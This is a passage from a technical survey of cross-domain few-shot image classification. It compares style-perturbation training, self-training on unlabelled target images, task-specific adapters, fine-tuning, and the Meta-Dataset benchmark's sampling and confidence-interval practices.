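With five support images per class, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cross-domain cases, by 1.7 points on average. With one support image per class, the average gain was 0.9 points, and accuracy fell in four of the 12 cases. The average 5-shot gain on miniImageNet's own novel classes was 1.8 points, about the same as on the four new datasets. The layers therefore seem to mostly reduce overfitting in general, because the gain should be larger where the domain changes if they specifically closed the gap between domains.

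All four targets are ordinary colour photographs. On BSCD-FSL, Guo and colleagues found that the same layers, with the recommended settings, lowered average accuracy from 59.78% to 56.72% for Prototypical Networks, from 54.48% to 52.60% for the Relation Network and from 50.21% to 46.55% for Matching Networks. With five images per class, Prototypical Networks lost 7 points on crops and 6 on satellite images, but less than one point on skin lesions and X-rays, where their accuracy was already low. The average for Matching Networks understates the damage, because their accuracy had an unexplained sharp drop at 50 images per class, which the layers partly reversed. With 5 and 20 images, the loss was 6.1 points.

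A loss this large may be specific to these training runs. Li and colleagues' 1-shot scores for the graph neural network average 45.55% on the four BSCD-FSL targets without the layers and 45.59% with them. Neither set of results shows an overall gain on images very unlike photographs.

Tseng and colleagues also describe a version that learns θ_γ and θ_β, since the 1,920 values in their network are too many to tune by hand. In each step, the program picks one source domain to train on and a second to stand in for the unseen target. It updates the network on the first with the layers in place, removes the layers, measures the loss on the second and adjusts θ_γ and θ_β to reduce it. With miniImageNet, cars, scenes and plants as sources, the graph neural network reached 73.11% accuracy on birds with the learned values, 70.37% with the hand-set values and 69.26% without the layers. The procedure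 needs at least two source domains, so it cannot be used with miniImageNet alone.

### Style changes chosen to raise the loss

Random changes of style include many that the network already handles well. Adversarial style perturbation looks for changes that make classification harder, and trains on those. The program treats the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel as variables and calculates how the classification loss would change if they changed. It then moves each of them a step in the direction that raises the loss:

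$$\mu_{adv}=\mu_{init}+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{sign}(G^\mu),\qquad \sigma_{adv}=\sigma_{init}+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{sign}(G^\sigma).$$

$G^\mu$ and $G^\sigma$ are the gradients of the loss, and the starting values are the image's own mean and standard deviation plus a little noise. The step sizes κ₁ and κ₂ are random choices from 0.008, 0.08 and 0.8. The feature map *F* then takes on the new style,

$$F_{adv}=\frac{F-\mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma_{adv}+\mu_{adv},$$

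and the network has to classify both versions correctly.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a higher mean and a lower standard deviation would increase the loss. Ignoring the noise, raising the mean by 0.08 and lowering the standard deviation by 0.8 gives 2.08 and 0.2. A value of 3, one standard deviation above the old mean, becomes 2.28. The channel still marks the same place in the image, but much more faintly.

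StyleAdv (2023) calculates the gradients from the whole image. SVasP (2025) adds gradients from random crops, and SRasP (2026) picks the two crops that the network classifies worst, which tend to show background. Li and colleagues found that gradients from such crops often conflict with the whole-image gradient. SRasP therefore multiplies each crop's gradient by its cosine similarity to the whole-image gradient, which shrinks the crop's gradient as the angle between the two approaches 90 degrees and reverses it beyond that. It then adds the normalised average of the scaled gradients to the whole-image gradient with a weight of 0.1.

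The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight target datasets, the four in BSCD-FSL plus CUB, Cars, Places and Plantae. Every method uses a ResNet-10 pre-trained on miniImageNet. ATA is an earlier method that makes whole training tasks harder.

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot | 5-shot, fine-tuned on the support set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network alone | 43.55 | 58.84 | – |
| Feature-wise transformation (2020) | 44.14 | 59.77 | – |
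| ATA (2021) | 43.84 | 60.89 | 64.85 |
| StyleAdv (2023) | 48.06 | 63.77 | 67.28 |
| SRasP (2026) | 50.24 | 65.78 | 68.52 |

Ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning averages 61.00% on the same eight targets in 5-shot tasks, so SRasP gains 7.5 points over it. Methods available in 2023 had already achieved most of this gain. The fine-tuned SVasP scored 68.30%, 0.22 points below SRasP, a difference that could be due to chance.

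The study's own baseline scored 62.05% in 5-shot tasks. Adding the corrected crop gradients raised the average by less than one point, and two additional training objectives added the other three points of the gain. One trains the network to classify the crops consistently with the whole image. The other pulls the features of the whole image towards those of its crops and away from those of the restyled image. Choosing the worst-classified crops was 0.8 points better than choosing them at random.

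Changing the starting network raised accuracy more than any of these methods did. With a small vision transformer pretrained without labels on all of ImageNet, SRasP reached 74.17% in 5-shot tasks before fine-tuning, 8.4 points more than with the ResNet-10. The gains were mainly on photographs. Accuracy on birds rose from 69.98% to 95.98%, but it rose by less than a point on X-rays and fell by 2.4 points on skin lesions.

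### A larger source of the same kind

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, trained a ResNet-18 on random subsets of ImageNet, varying either the number of classes or the number of images per class. They then classified images from other datasets by the nearest class mean. For networks trained with labels, adding classes helped far more than adding images per class, which soon stopped helping.

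Average error fell as a power of the number of training classes, so each doubling multiplied the error by about the same factor. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between error and the number of classes was −0.999 for ordinary classification training and −0.995 for Prototypical Networks. Training on more images of a class helps a network recognise that class, but few-shot tasks use other classes. For MoCo, which trains without labels, only the total number of images mattered.

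As the amount of ImageNet training data grew, the error on skin lesions and Omniglot's handwritten characters first fell and then rose, especially for networks trained with labels. Luo, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among 36 published networks trained on ImageNet with labels. On aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers, few-shot accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy until ImageNet error reached about 23%, the level of the best networks of 2017, and fell as ImageNet accuracy improved further. In a comparison of 32 networks trained without labels, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also had higher few-shot accuracy.

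### Unlabelled images from the target

Hospitals and satellite operators often hold many images that no expert has labelled. Phoo and Hariharan (2020), in *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences*, introduce STARTUP, a method that uses such images to adapt the feature extractor before the first few-shot task.

1. A first network, the teacher, trains on the labelled source images in the ordinary way.
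2. The teacher classifies every unlabelled target image. Its output is a list of probabilities over the 64 base classes of miniImageNet.
3. A second network, the student, starts from the teacher's feature extractor with a new classifier. It trains on the labelled source images and the teacher's lists together.

The student's objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1{N_B}\sum_{i}\ell_{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac1{N_u}\sum_{j}\ell_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_j),\bar y_j\big)+\ell_{SimCLR}.$$

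The first term is the classification loss on the $N_B$ source images. The second measures how far the student's probabilities for each of the $N_u$ target images are from the teacher's probabilities $\bar y_j$. The third is the SimCLR loss, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same target image. After training, the extractor stays fixed and each task gets a new linear classifier.

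The teacher's labels for satellite images are all wrong, since none of the base classes occurs in them, but the labels can still be useful because they group the images. For example, if the teacher gives most river images a 40% probability of being a certain species of snake, and gives forest images quite different probabilities, training the student to reproduce these probabilities pushes rivers and forests apart in the student's features.

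Phoo and Hariharan took a random 20% of each BSCD-FSL dataset as unlabelled images and drew the test tasks from the rest. Their method, STARTUP, raised 1-shot accuracy by an average of 2.9 points over the best earlier approach. The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent on the two hardest targets.

| Training of the feature extractor | ISIC | ChestX |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 43.08 | 26.71 |
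| SimCLR on target images only | 36.09 | 25.02 |
| Source labels, then SimCLR on target images | 45.96 | 26.95 |
| STARTUP without the SimCLR term | 46.48 | 26.68 |
| STARTUP | 47.22 | 26.94 |

On skin lesions, the teacher's lists alone account for 3.4 of the 4.1 points gained over source labels. On X-rays, all methods that use source labels score about the same, so the unlabelled images do not help.

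These results conflict with those of Oh and colleagues, who also used 20% of the images and a ResNet-10. In their experiments, SimCLR trained only on unlabelled skin lesions reached 46.76%, almost 11 points higher than in these results and close to STARTUP's score. How a network trains on the unlabelled images evidently matters as much as whether it also uses the source data. Baseline scores also vary between studies. On EuroSAT, ordinary pre-training with a frozen extractor scored 75.69% for Guo and colleagues and 80.30% for Phoo and Hariharan, who used a different batch size and tested on 80% of the images. That difference is larger than the average gain from STARTUP.

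Dynamic Distillation, a method from 2021, replaces the fixed teacher with one that improves during training. The network first trains on the labelled source images, and the teacher and the student start as copies of it. For each unlabelled target image, the teacher receives a lightly altered copy, for example a crop, and the student a heavily altered one with changed colours and blur. The program sharpens the teacher's probabilities, so that the most likely classes gain weight, and trains the student to predict them from its harder copy. The student also keeps training on the source labels. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's,

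$$\theta_{teacher}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{teacher}+(1-m)\,\theta_{student},$$

with *m* close to 1. In STARTUP the teacher never sees a target image during its training, so its groupings stay those of a network trained only on photographs. In Dynamic Distillation the groupings can change as the features adapt.

Both methods rely on assumptions that the strict version of the problem excludes. The target domain must be known in advance, and the student must be trained separately for each target, with the labelled source images still available. In the experiments, the unlabelled images also come from the same classes as the test tasks. A real archive may contain many other classes and few or no examples of a rare disease, so the gain on that disease could be smaller.

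### Which weights to train on the support set

Adapting the model at test time needs no extra data, but the support set may hold only 25 images, so training all of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 risks overfitting. On BSCD-FSL, training only the last layer of the extractor worked as well on average as training every layer. Another option is to freeze the extractor's original weights and train a small number of new ones added inside it.

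Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters*, attach a small transformation to each convolutional layer. If $f_{\phi_l}$ is layer *l* with its frozen weights and *h* is its input, the adapted layer calculates

$$f_{\{\phi_l,\alpha\}}(h)=f_{\phi_l}(h)+h*\alpha,$$

where α is a matrix of new weights with a row and a column for every channel, and \* applies it separately at each position of the feature map. The original output passes through unchanged and the adapter adds a correction to it. A convolution that looks at 3 × 3 positions has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, and the adapter has one. All the adapters together therefore add only about 11% to the size of the network.

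One more matrix follows the last layer. It starts as the identity, so it changes nothing at first. The learner then assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. For each task, the program trains the adapters and the final matrix from scratch on the support set for 40 steps, then discards them.

Li, Liu and Bilen compared the options on tasks from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines 13 image datasets and varies the number of classes and images from task to task. The extractor had trained on eight of the datasets but not on the other five (traffic signs, COCO, handwritten digits and two sets of everyday objects). The table shows average accuracy in percent on classes that the extractor had not trained on.

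| What the support set trains | New weights | Five new datasets | Eight training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Final matrix only | 2% | 70.6 | 80.4 |
| One scale per channel | 0.06% | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| All weights of the extractor | none | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Adapters | 11% | 76.5 | 79.5 |
| Adapters and final matrix | 13% | 78.1 | 80.4 |

Training one scale per channel recovers more than half of the full method's gain on the new datasets and adds about one weight for every 1,700 in the network. It is close to adjusting the normalisation layers, which also multiply each channel by a number. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that many errors on new domains come from channels with the wrong weight.

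On the new datasets, training all the weights works as well as using adapters, but it lowers accuracy on the datasets used to train the extractor, for example from 66.2% to 57.6% on fungi. Removing the residual connection, so that each adapter transformed the layer's output instead of adding to it, lowered average accuracy on the new datasets from 76.5% to 72.8%.

The gains were larger with an extractor trained only on ImageNet. The table compares the same ResNet-18 with and without adapters and the final matrix.

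| Test dataset | Without adapters | With adapters | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 47.4 | 82.5 | 35.1 |
| Aircraft | 49.5 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 53.9 | 67.6 | 13.7 |
| Omniglot | 67.4 | 78.2 | 10.8 |
| Birds | 71.2 | 74.9 | 3.7 |
| Fungi | 41.6 | 44.7 | 3.1 |
| Average of nine new datasets | 60.5 | 71.9 | 11.4 |

Much of the gain depends on the large support sets in Meta-Dataset, which average roughly 300 to 400 images on most of the datasets. In the experiments with eight training datasets, the full method beat the final matrix alone by 7.5 points on new datasets in the standard tasks, 6.2 points with five images per class, and only one point in 5-way 1-shot tasks.

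Plain fine-tuning does better when the extractor and the new classifier have different learning rates. Luo, Wu and colleagues found that the best rate for the extractor is usually much smaller than the best rate for the classifier, while earlier work had used one rate for both. With separate rates, fine-tuning all the weights beat adapters on 23 of the 24 trained networks where they tried both. For a ResNet-12 trained on miniImageNet, average 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the Meta-Dataset targets was 66.96% with class means, 74.30% with adapters and 74.89% with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning led even with one image per class, 54.68% to 53.81%.

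They also explain why fine-tuning had a reputation for overfitting. The original Meta-Dataset study tested each adaptation method with a different feature extractor. Later studies of adapters copied its fine-tuning scores and compared them with results from their own methods, which used stronger extractors.

The advantage of fine-tuning grew with the total number of support images, whether from more classes or more images per class. It was also larger on sketches than on ImageNet classes, consistent with Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' finding that adaptation helps more across domains. The main drawback of fine-tuning is that it takes minutes to hours per task, compared with less than a second for class means.

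### Using the query images together

In an ordinary test, the learner classifies each query image separately. Transductive methods use all the query images of a task together, without their labels. In a 5-way 5-shot task, this adds 75 unlabelled images to the 25 labelled ones.

The additional images show what the target domain looks like, such as how bright the X-rays are on average, and where the classes lie. A single query image gives almost no information about either. Suppose the values for one class's images on some channel have a standard deviation of 2. The mean of five support images then has a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.89. If the learner could correctly add the 15 query images of that class, the standard error would fall to 2/√20, or 0.45.

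The transductive fine-tuning that Guo and colleagues tested uses only the first kind, calculating the normalisation statistics from the query images. With five images per class, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points on satellite images, 1.6 on skin lesions and 1.4 on crops, but only 0.1 on X-rays. The average gain fell from 1.4 points with five images per class to 0.7 with 50, as the larger support set supplied more of the same information.

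Using the query images can also lower accuracy. Simple CNAPS predicts a few task-specific weights from the support set, and a later version also uses the query images to refine its estimates of the classes. In the scores that Li, Liu and Bilen collected, the later version scored on average 1.4 points higher on datasets seen in training but 0.9 points lower on new ones, with a drop of more than 6 points on COCO. If the initial predictions are often wrong, adding the query images to the classes reinforces the errors.

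A transductive score should therefore carry a note when it appears beside an ordinary one. Luo, Wu and colleagues mark their MAML results because MAML's normalisation layers used statistics from the query images and its accuracy under fine-tuning was, in their words, "much higher, unfair". Transductive classification is realistic for a satellite operator, who may well have thousands of images to classify at once, but not for a doctor with one patient. The test episodes also contain exactly 15 query images of every class, a balance that real batches rarely have.

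### Whether training and adaptation can be chosen separately

Someone who builds a few-shot learner has to choose a way of training the network and a way of adapting it. Luo, Wu and colleagues asked whether the best choice of one depends on the other. They combined 25 trained networks with eight adaptation methods and tested the pairs on 2,000 tasks from each Meta-Dataset target except ImageNet. They define training method *b* as at least as good as *a* if, for every adaptation method,

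$$\mathrm{Avg}_a-\mathrm{CI}_a<\mathrm{Avg}_b+\mathrm{CI}_b,$$

where Avg is average accuracy and CI is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. The two choices count as independent if this rule puts all the training methods in one order and, with the roles reversed, does the same for the adaptation methods. They conclude that it does. A selection of their 5-way 5-shot results, in percent, shows both the pattern and an exception.

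| Training method | Source and network | Class means | Adapters | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | miniImageNet, ResNet-12 | 63.71 | 70.44 | 74.23 |
| Ordinary classification | miniImageNet, ResNet-12 | 66.96 | 74.30 | 74.89 |
| S2M2 | miniImageNet, wide ResNet | 68.67 | 74.94 | 76.89 |
| Prototypical Networks | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.40 | 74.15 | 78.42 |
| Ordinary classification | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.96 | 84.07 | 84.92 |

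The adaptation methods keep their order in every row, and the largest differences between training methods hold in every column. The order of the third and fourth rows, however, changes with the adaptation method. With fine-tuning, Prototypical Networks trained on ImageNet beat S2M2 (ordinary training with extra objectives) by 1.5 points. With a frozen extractor and a trained final matrix, S2M2 leads by 1.2 points, 70.88% to 69.69%. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison, so by the definition above these two methods have no order.

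The independence is therefore approximate. It is easy to see here because the 25 networks differ so much, from a four-layer network trained on miniImageNet to CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. When choosing between two similar networks, it is safer to test both with the intended adaptation method.

Fine-tuning also narrows the gap between meta-learning and ordinary training. On the same ResNet-12 and miniImageNet images, ordinary training led Prototypical Networks by 3.25 points with class means, but by only 0.66 points after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 25 labelled target images can thus recover most of the accuracy lost through episodic training. Gains that methods such as SRasP show with a frozen extractor may also shrink after fine-tuning. SRasP's lead over ATA, for example, fell from 4.9 points to 3.7.

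### Learning rates and step counts without target data

Fine-tuning requires a learning rate and a number of steps, which are usually chosen by trying several values on a validation set. A new target domain has no such set. Luo, Wu and colleagues searched for the best values on the validation classes of the target datasets. For traffic signs, which have no validation classes, they averaged the best values from the other datasets. Their finding that fine-tuning beats adapters therefore applies when the settings are good, and does not show how either method performs when they are chosen without a validation set.

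Li, Liu and Bilen followed the settings of an earlier method, with learning rates ten times higher on the last five datasets of Meta-Dataset than on the first eight. Those five were new to the extractor in their main experiments. To choose a rate, a user would have to know which group a new task resembles before adapting to it. The number of steps mattered less, since average accuracy was stable from about 20 steps.

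Guo and colleagues used the same learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes through the support set for every target, and left the choice of better values to future work. They suggest tuning on held-out source data or on datasets similar to the target. Source data is already available, but it probably favours learning rates that are too small, because a network needs less adaptation on images like those it trained on. A dataset similar to the target would be better, if one exists.

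The remaining option is to split the support set, train on one part and check on the other. Guo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation in this way for a related choice, which layers to use from five networks pre-trained on different photo collections. They fine-tuned each network on the support set and selected the layers whose features gave the lowest error on the held-out images. With five images per class, accuracy averaged 61.4% on the four BSCD-FSL targets, the same as when using all the layers. With 50 images per class, it averaged 74.3%, compared with 73.8% for all the layers.

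Cross-validation is weak at five images per class because the support set yields only 25 held-out predictions. An accuracy of 60% measured on 25 images has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish two learning rates whose true accuracies differ by three points. With 250 images, the standard error is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a large mistake in the learning rate.

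## Benchmarks built from many datasets, and what pooling the training data does

The methods so far start from one source domain and then try to recover the lost accuracy. A learner could instead train on several kinds of image from the start, so that fewer targets are new to it. The usual test of this idea is Meta-Dataset, the benchmark on which Li, Liu and Bilen compared their adapters. Pooling its training data raised the accuracy of Prototypical Networks by 16 to 20 points on three of the datasets in the pool, but lowered it slightly on the two outside it.

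### Ten datasets in one benchmark

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten existing image collections. The class counts below come from the benchmark's official code page.

| Dataset | What the images show | Training classes | Validation classes | Test classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Everyday photographs | 712 | 158 | 130 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 883 | 81 | 659 |
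| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Birds (CUB) | Bird species | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Textures | Surfaces, sorted by texture | 33 | 7 | 7 |
| Quick Draw | Sketches by players of a drawing game | 241 | 52 | 52 |
| Fungi | Species of wild mushroom | 994 | 200 | 200 |
| Flowers | Kinds of flower | 71 | 15 | 16 |
| Traffic Signs | German road signs | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| COCO (or MSCOCO) | Everyday objects, cropped from larger photographs | 0 | 40 | 40 |

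Eight datasets supply a total of 3,144 training classes, and each has other classes reserved for testing. Traffic Signs and COCO supply no training classes, so they are the only datasets absent from the training data when a learner trains on the other eight.

The ImageNet split follows WordNet. All carnivores go to the validation set and all devices to the test set, so the test classes are far in meaning from the training classes. Omniglot is split by alphabet, so the test characters come from 20 alphabets that the learner has not trained on.

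Later work added three test-only datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of everyday objects). Averages from before and after this change are not comparable. MNIST is easy, and the eight methods that Li, Liu and Bilen list score between 90.6% and 96.7% on it. One of them, URL, averages 60.3% on Traffic Signs and COCO, but 70.6% on all five unseen datasets.

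### How the benchmark draws an episode

Every 5-way 5-shot task has five classes with five support images each. Meta-Dataset varies both numbers and draws all the classes in an episode from one dataset.

1. It picks a dataset, each with equal probability.
2. It picks the classes. For most datasets it draws a number between 5 and 50, or up to the number available if that is smaller, and then draws that many classes at random. For ImageNet, it picks a WordNet category that contains between 5 and 392 of the classes and takes all of them, or a random 50 if there are more. A narrow category gives a fine-grained task and a broad one a coarse task. For Omniglot, it picks one alphabet and draws all the characters from it.
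3. It sets the number of query images, which is the same for every class: 10, or half the images of the smallest class if that is less.
4. It sets the total size of the support set. With $n_c$ for the number of images in class *c*, *q* for the query images per class and β for a random number between 0 and 1, the total is

$$|S|=\min\Big\{500,\ \sum_c \lceil \beta\,\min(100,\;n_c-q)\rceil\Big\}.$$

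5. It divides the support set among the classes. Each class gets one image, and the rest are shared out roughly in proportion to $n_c$, after multiplying each $n_c$ by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.

Suppose the program has drawn five classes with 20, 40, 60, 100 and 180 images, and β is 0.2. Each class supplies 10 query images. The support total is 2 + 6 + 10 + 18 + 20 = 56. If all the random factors equal 1, the classes receive 3, 6, 8, 13 and 23 support images, which add up to 53 because of rounding down. If the smallest class draws a factor of 2 and the largest a factor of 0.5, they receive 7 and 14 instead of 3 and 23.

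Triantafillou and colleagues chose unequal shots because they assume that class sizes in a dataset roughly reflect how often the classes occur in reality. Varying the shots also shows differences between methods that are not visible in a fixed task. Prototypical Networks did best with very few images per class but stopped improving early, as they did on BSCD-FSL, while fine-tuning, Matching Networks and MAML gained more from extra images.

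### ImageNet alone against all eight sources

Triantafillou and colleagues trained seven learners twice, once on ImageNet's training classes and once on the training classes of all eight datasets. The meta-learners trained on episodes from the sampler just described, while the two non-episodic learners trained one ordinary classifier on all the classes at once. One of these two, Finetune, then trains on the support set, much like the Baseline of Chen and colleagues. Proto-MAML, a new method, runs first-order MAML but initializes each task's classifier from the class prototypes.

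The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 600 test episodes per dataset, with confidence intervals of about ±1 point. The last two columns show how much pooling changes accuracy for two other learners.

| Test dataset | Prototypical Networks, ImageNet only | Prototypical Networks, all eight | Change (points) | Change for Proto-MAML | Change for Finetune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 59.98 | 79.56 | +19.6 | +19.3 | +10.3 |
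| Aircraft | 53.10 | 71.14 | +18.0 | +19.3 | +3.3 |
| Quick Draw | 48.96 | 64.88 | +15.9 | +15.3 | +4.5 |
| Flowers | 85.27 | 86.85 | +1.6 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| Fungi | 39.71 | 40.26 | +0.6 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 66.56 | 65.18 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Birds | 68.79 | 67.01 | −1.8 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet | 50.50 | 44.50 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| Traffic Signs (held out) | 47.12 | 46.48 | −0.6 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
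| COCO (held out) | 41.00 | 39.87 | −1.1 | −2.0 | +0.3 |

The large gains from pooling come on datasets that contribute classes to the training pool. The test characters in Omniglot are new to the learner, but after pooled training it has seen hundreds of other handwritten characters. For Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw, pooling therefore turns a cross-domain test into an in-domain one, like testing on miniImageNet's novel classes.

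Adding a dataset to the training pool does not always improve accuracy on that dataset. For Prototypical Networks, accuracy on birds, textures, fungi and flowers changed by less than two points, probably because training on ImageNet alone already provides most of what is useful for these datasets. All seven learners lost accuracy on ImageNet. The meta-learners may have lost accuracy because only one training episode in eight came from ImageNet under pooling.

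Results on the held-out datasets vary more between learners than is apparent from the table. On Traffic Signs, pooling raised the accuracy of Matching Networks by 7.8 points and lowered that of MAML by 8.0, and the average change over the seven learners was +0.3 points. On COCO, pooling lowered accuracy for six of the seven, and the average change was −2.5 points.

On Traffic Signs, accuracy depended far more on how a learner used the support set than on the choice of training data. Finetune scored 66.8% with ImageNet training, 20 points above Prototypical Networks. On COCO, however, Prototypical Networks led by 6 points.

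In *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*, Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) tested models on more than two held-out datasets. They merged Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a transfer-learning benchmark whose tasks each supply 1,000 labelled images, and reserved ImageNet for training. The 18 VTAB tasks in the merged benchmark range from pets and house numbers to satellite images.

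For Prototypical Networks, pooling raised average accuracy on the eight remaining Meta-Dataset sources from 53.80% to 60.34%, with Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw accounting for 90% of the gain. Average accuracy on the 18 VTAB tasks fell from 42.01% to 40.19%, with losses on 13 of them. Accuracy on Traffic Signs and COCO again fell slightly. Accuracy on flowers had risen by 1.6 points when the training pool included them, but it fell by almost 5 points here, where flowers were a VTAB task and no longer in the pool. The two flower tests also differ in support-set size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

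Accuracy can also depend heavily on whether the source data covers the target's subject. Dumoulin and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on the 300 million images of JFT, with and without the classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi, which hold about 3% of the images. Without those classes, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 87.1% to 73.1% on aircraft and from 92.5% to 79.2% on birds, but by only one point on fungi. Scores on the other datasets hardly changed. Removing copies of the test images from JFT made no difference, so the accuracy did not come from memorizing them.

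### Controls for episodic training and starting weights

A meta-learner differs from an ordinary classifier in both how it trains and how it classifies. To separate these two effects, Triantafillou and colleagues trained feature extractors as ordinary classifiers, without episodes, and then applied the classification rules of Prototypical Networks, Matching Networks and Proto-MAML. They could not do this for the Relation Network because its relation module must be trained on episodes.

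Episodic training usually gave a small advantage over these controls when ImageNet was the only source, but with all eight sources the advantage often disappeared, and episodic training sometimes lowered accuracy. Much of the meta-learners' performance therefore comes from ordinary training plus a simple classification rule. The results also suggest that drawing each episode from a randomly chosen dataset is a poor way to use a mixed pool.

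The starting weights also had a large effect. Each meta-learner could start episodic training from random weights or from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Pre-training usually helped on photographs, especially ImageNet, birds, fungi, flowers and COCO, and MAML benefited most. It tended to hurt accuracy on Omniglot, Quick Draw and Aircraft, the three datasets that gained from pooling.

Triantafillou and colleagues chose between the two starting points, along with the other settings, by accuracy on ImageNet's validation classes. This favours settings that suit photographs, so the pooled results may understate how much the extra data could help with drawings and handwriting. They acknowledge that validating on ImageNet alone is probably not the best option, but worried that averaging over all the validation sets would give too much weight to large datasets or to natural images.

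### Comparing learners by average rank

Because accuracy differs so much between the ten datasets, Triantafillou and colleagues compare learners by rank. On each dataset the best learner gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. If two learners do not differ significantly, both get the mean of their ranks. For example, Prototypical Networks (50.50%) and Proto-MAML (49.53%) both get 1.5 on ImageNet. The final score is the average rank over the ten datasets, so lower is better. Proto-MAML came first in both training conditions, with 1.85 for ImageNet alone and 1.5 for all datasets.

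A method's average rank depends on which other methods are in the table. Among the original seven learners trained on ImageNet, Prototypical Networks rank ahead of Finetune, with an average of 2.65 against 2.9. In the later leaderboard of 15 methods on the code page, the same accuracies put Finetune ahead, 9.45 to 9.75. Several newer methods score between the two on Aircraft and Traffic Signs, where Finetune is far ahead, and each one widens the gap in rank there. Finetune has the higher average accuracy in both tables, 56.96% to 56.10%.

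Careful tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Triantafillou and colleagues first ran MAML with an inner step size of 0.01. They later tried larger values and found that about 0.1 worked best. This raised MAML's accuracy by an average of 14 points when it was trained on ImageNet.

Some published Traffic Signs scores are also too high because of a fault in example code. The images come in sequences of 30 video frames of the same physical sign. According to the bug report *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*, code copied from the benchmark's introduction notebook did not shuffle the frames, so the support and query sets often contained nearly identical images. Code that used the benchmark's own training loop did not have this problem.

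### What a confidence interval covers

The usual 95% confidence interval is the average accuracy plus or minus

$$1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between episodes and *T* is the number of episodes. The formula assumes that the episodes are independent, but episodes drawn from one small test set share most of their images.

The Textures test set has 840 images, and a 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 query images per class uses 100. Six hundred episodes therefore use each image about 71 times on average. Drawing more episodes would shrink the confidence interval towards zero, even with the same 840 images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an interval shows how much the average would vary if someone drew new episodes from the same images, but does not cover the variation from collecting new images.

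To cover that variation, Lafargue and colleagues draw episodes without replacement, so no image appears twice, and stop when the images run out. On Textures this allows only about eight episodes. A linear classifier on CLIP features scores 84.00 ± 4.50 there, compared with 79.59 ± 0.52 when episodes are drawn with replacement. On nine Meta-Dataset test sets, the intervals were on average 3.8 times as wide without replacement as with it. On Quick Draw they were narrower (±0.36 against ±0.66), because its 7.7 million test images allowed far more than 600 episodes.

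The wide intervals leave many comparisons undecided, and testing both methods on the same episodes helps. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the accuracies of two methods on episode *t*, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t-B_t)=\mathrm{Var}(A_t)+\mathrm{Var}(B_t)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_t,B_t).$$

Episodes that are hard for one method tend to be hard for another. On Traffic Signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675 across episodes. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 8.1 points when both are tested on the same episodes, compared with 14.1 points when they are tested on separate episodes.

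Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between pairings of a pre-trained network with an adaptation method. The usual confidence intervals, computed with replacement, gave a clear winner in 114 comparisons. Intervals without replacement gave one in 57, and paired tests without replacement in 94. Paired tests did not confirm 12 of the original 114. The team also found that 15 query images per class is too many for the narrowest intervals. The best number in 5-shot tasks is about five, because smaller episodes leave enough images to create more episodes.

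In one case, on Traffic Signs, fine-tuning DINO (a network trained without labels) beat class means on CLIP features under the usual test but lost under the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can be better on one dataset but worse on the distribution it was drawn from. Another explanation is that the two procedures test different mixtures of tasks. The same linear classifier on CLIP features had an average accuracy on Traffic Signs of 82.99% when sampling with replacement and 77.02% without, a gap much wider than either interval. Sampling until the images run out may change how often each class appears. Traffic Signs images are also video frames, which are not independent, so even the wider intervals are probably too narrow.

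Both kinds of interval are computed for a fixed trained network, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which a comparison of training methods should include.

### Tasks made of unrelated classes

The choice of classes affects a score as much as the choice of images. Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*, examined tieredImageNet, which has 160 test classes. Five classes drawn at random are usually unrelated. In one typical task, the learner must tell apart bathtubs, cabbages, pizzas, cardoons and a breed of dog. In the industrial projects that Bennequin and colleagues had worked on, the classes were similar, such as different circuit boards or floor coverings.

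They measure how unrelated the classes of a task are with a distance based on WordNet,

$$D(c_1,c_2)=2\log|a|-\log|c_1|-\log|c_2|,$$

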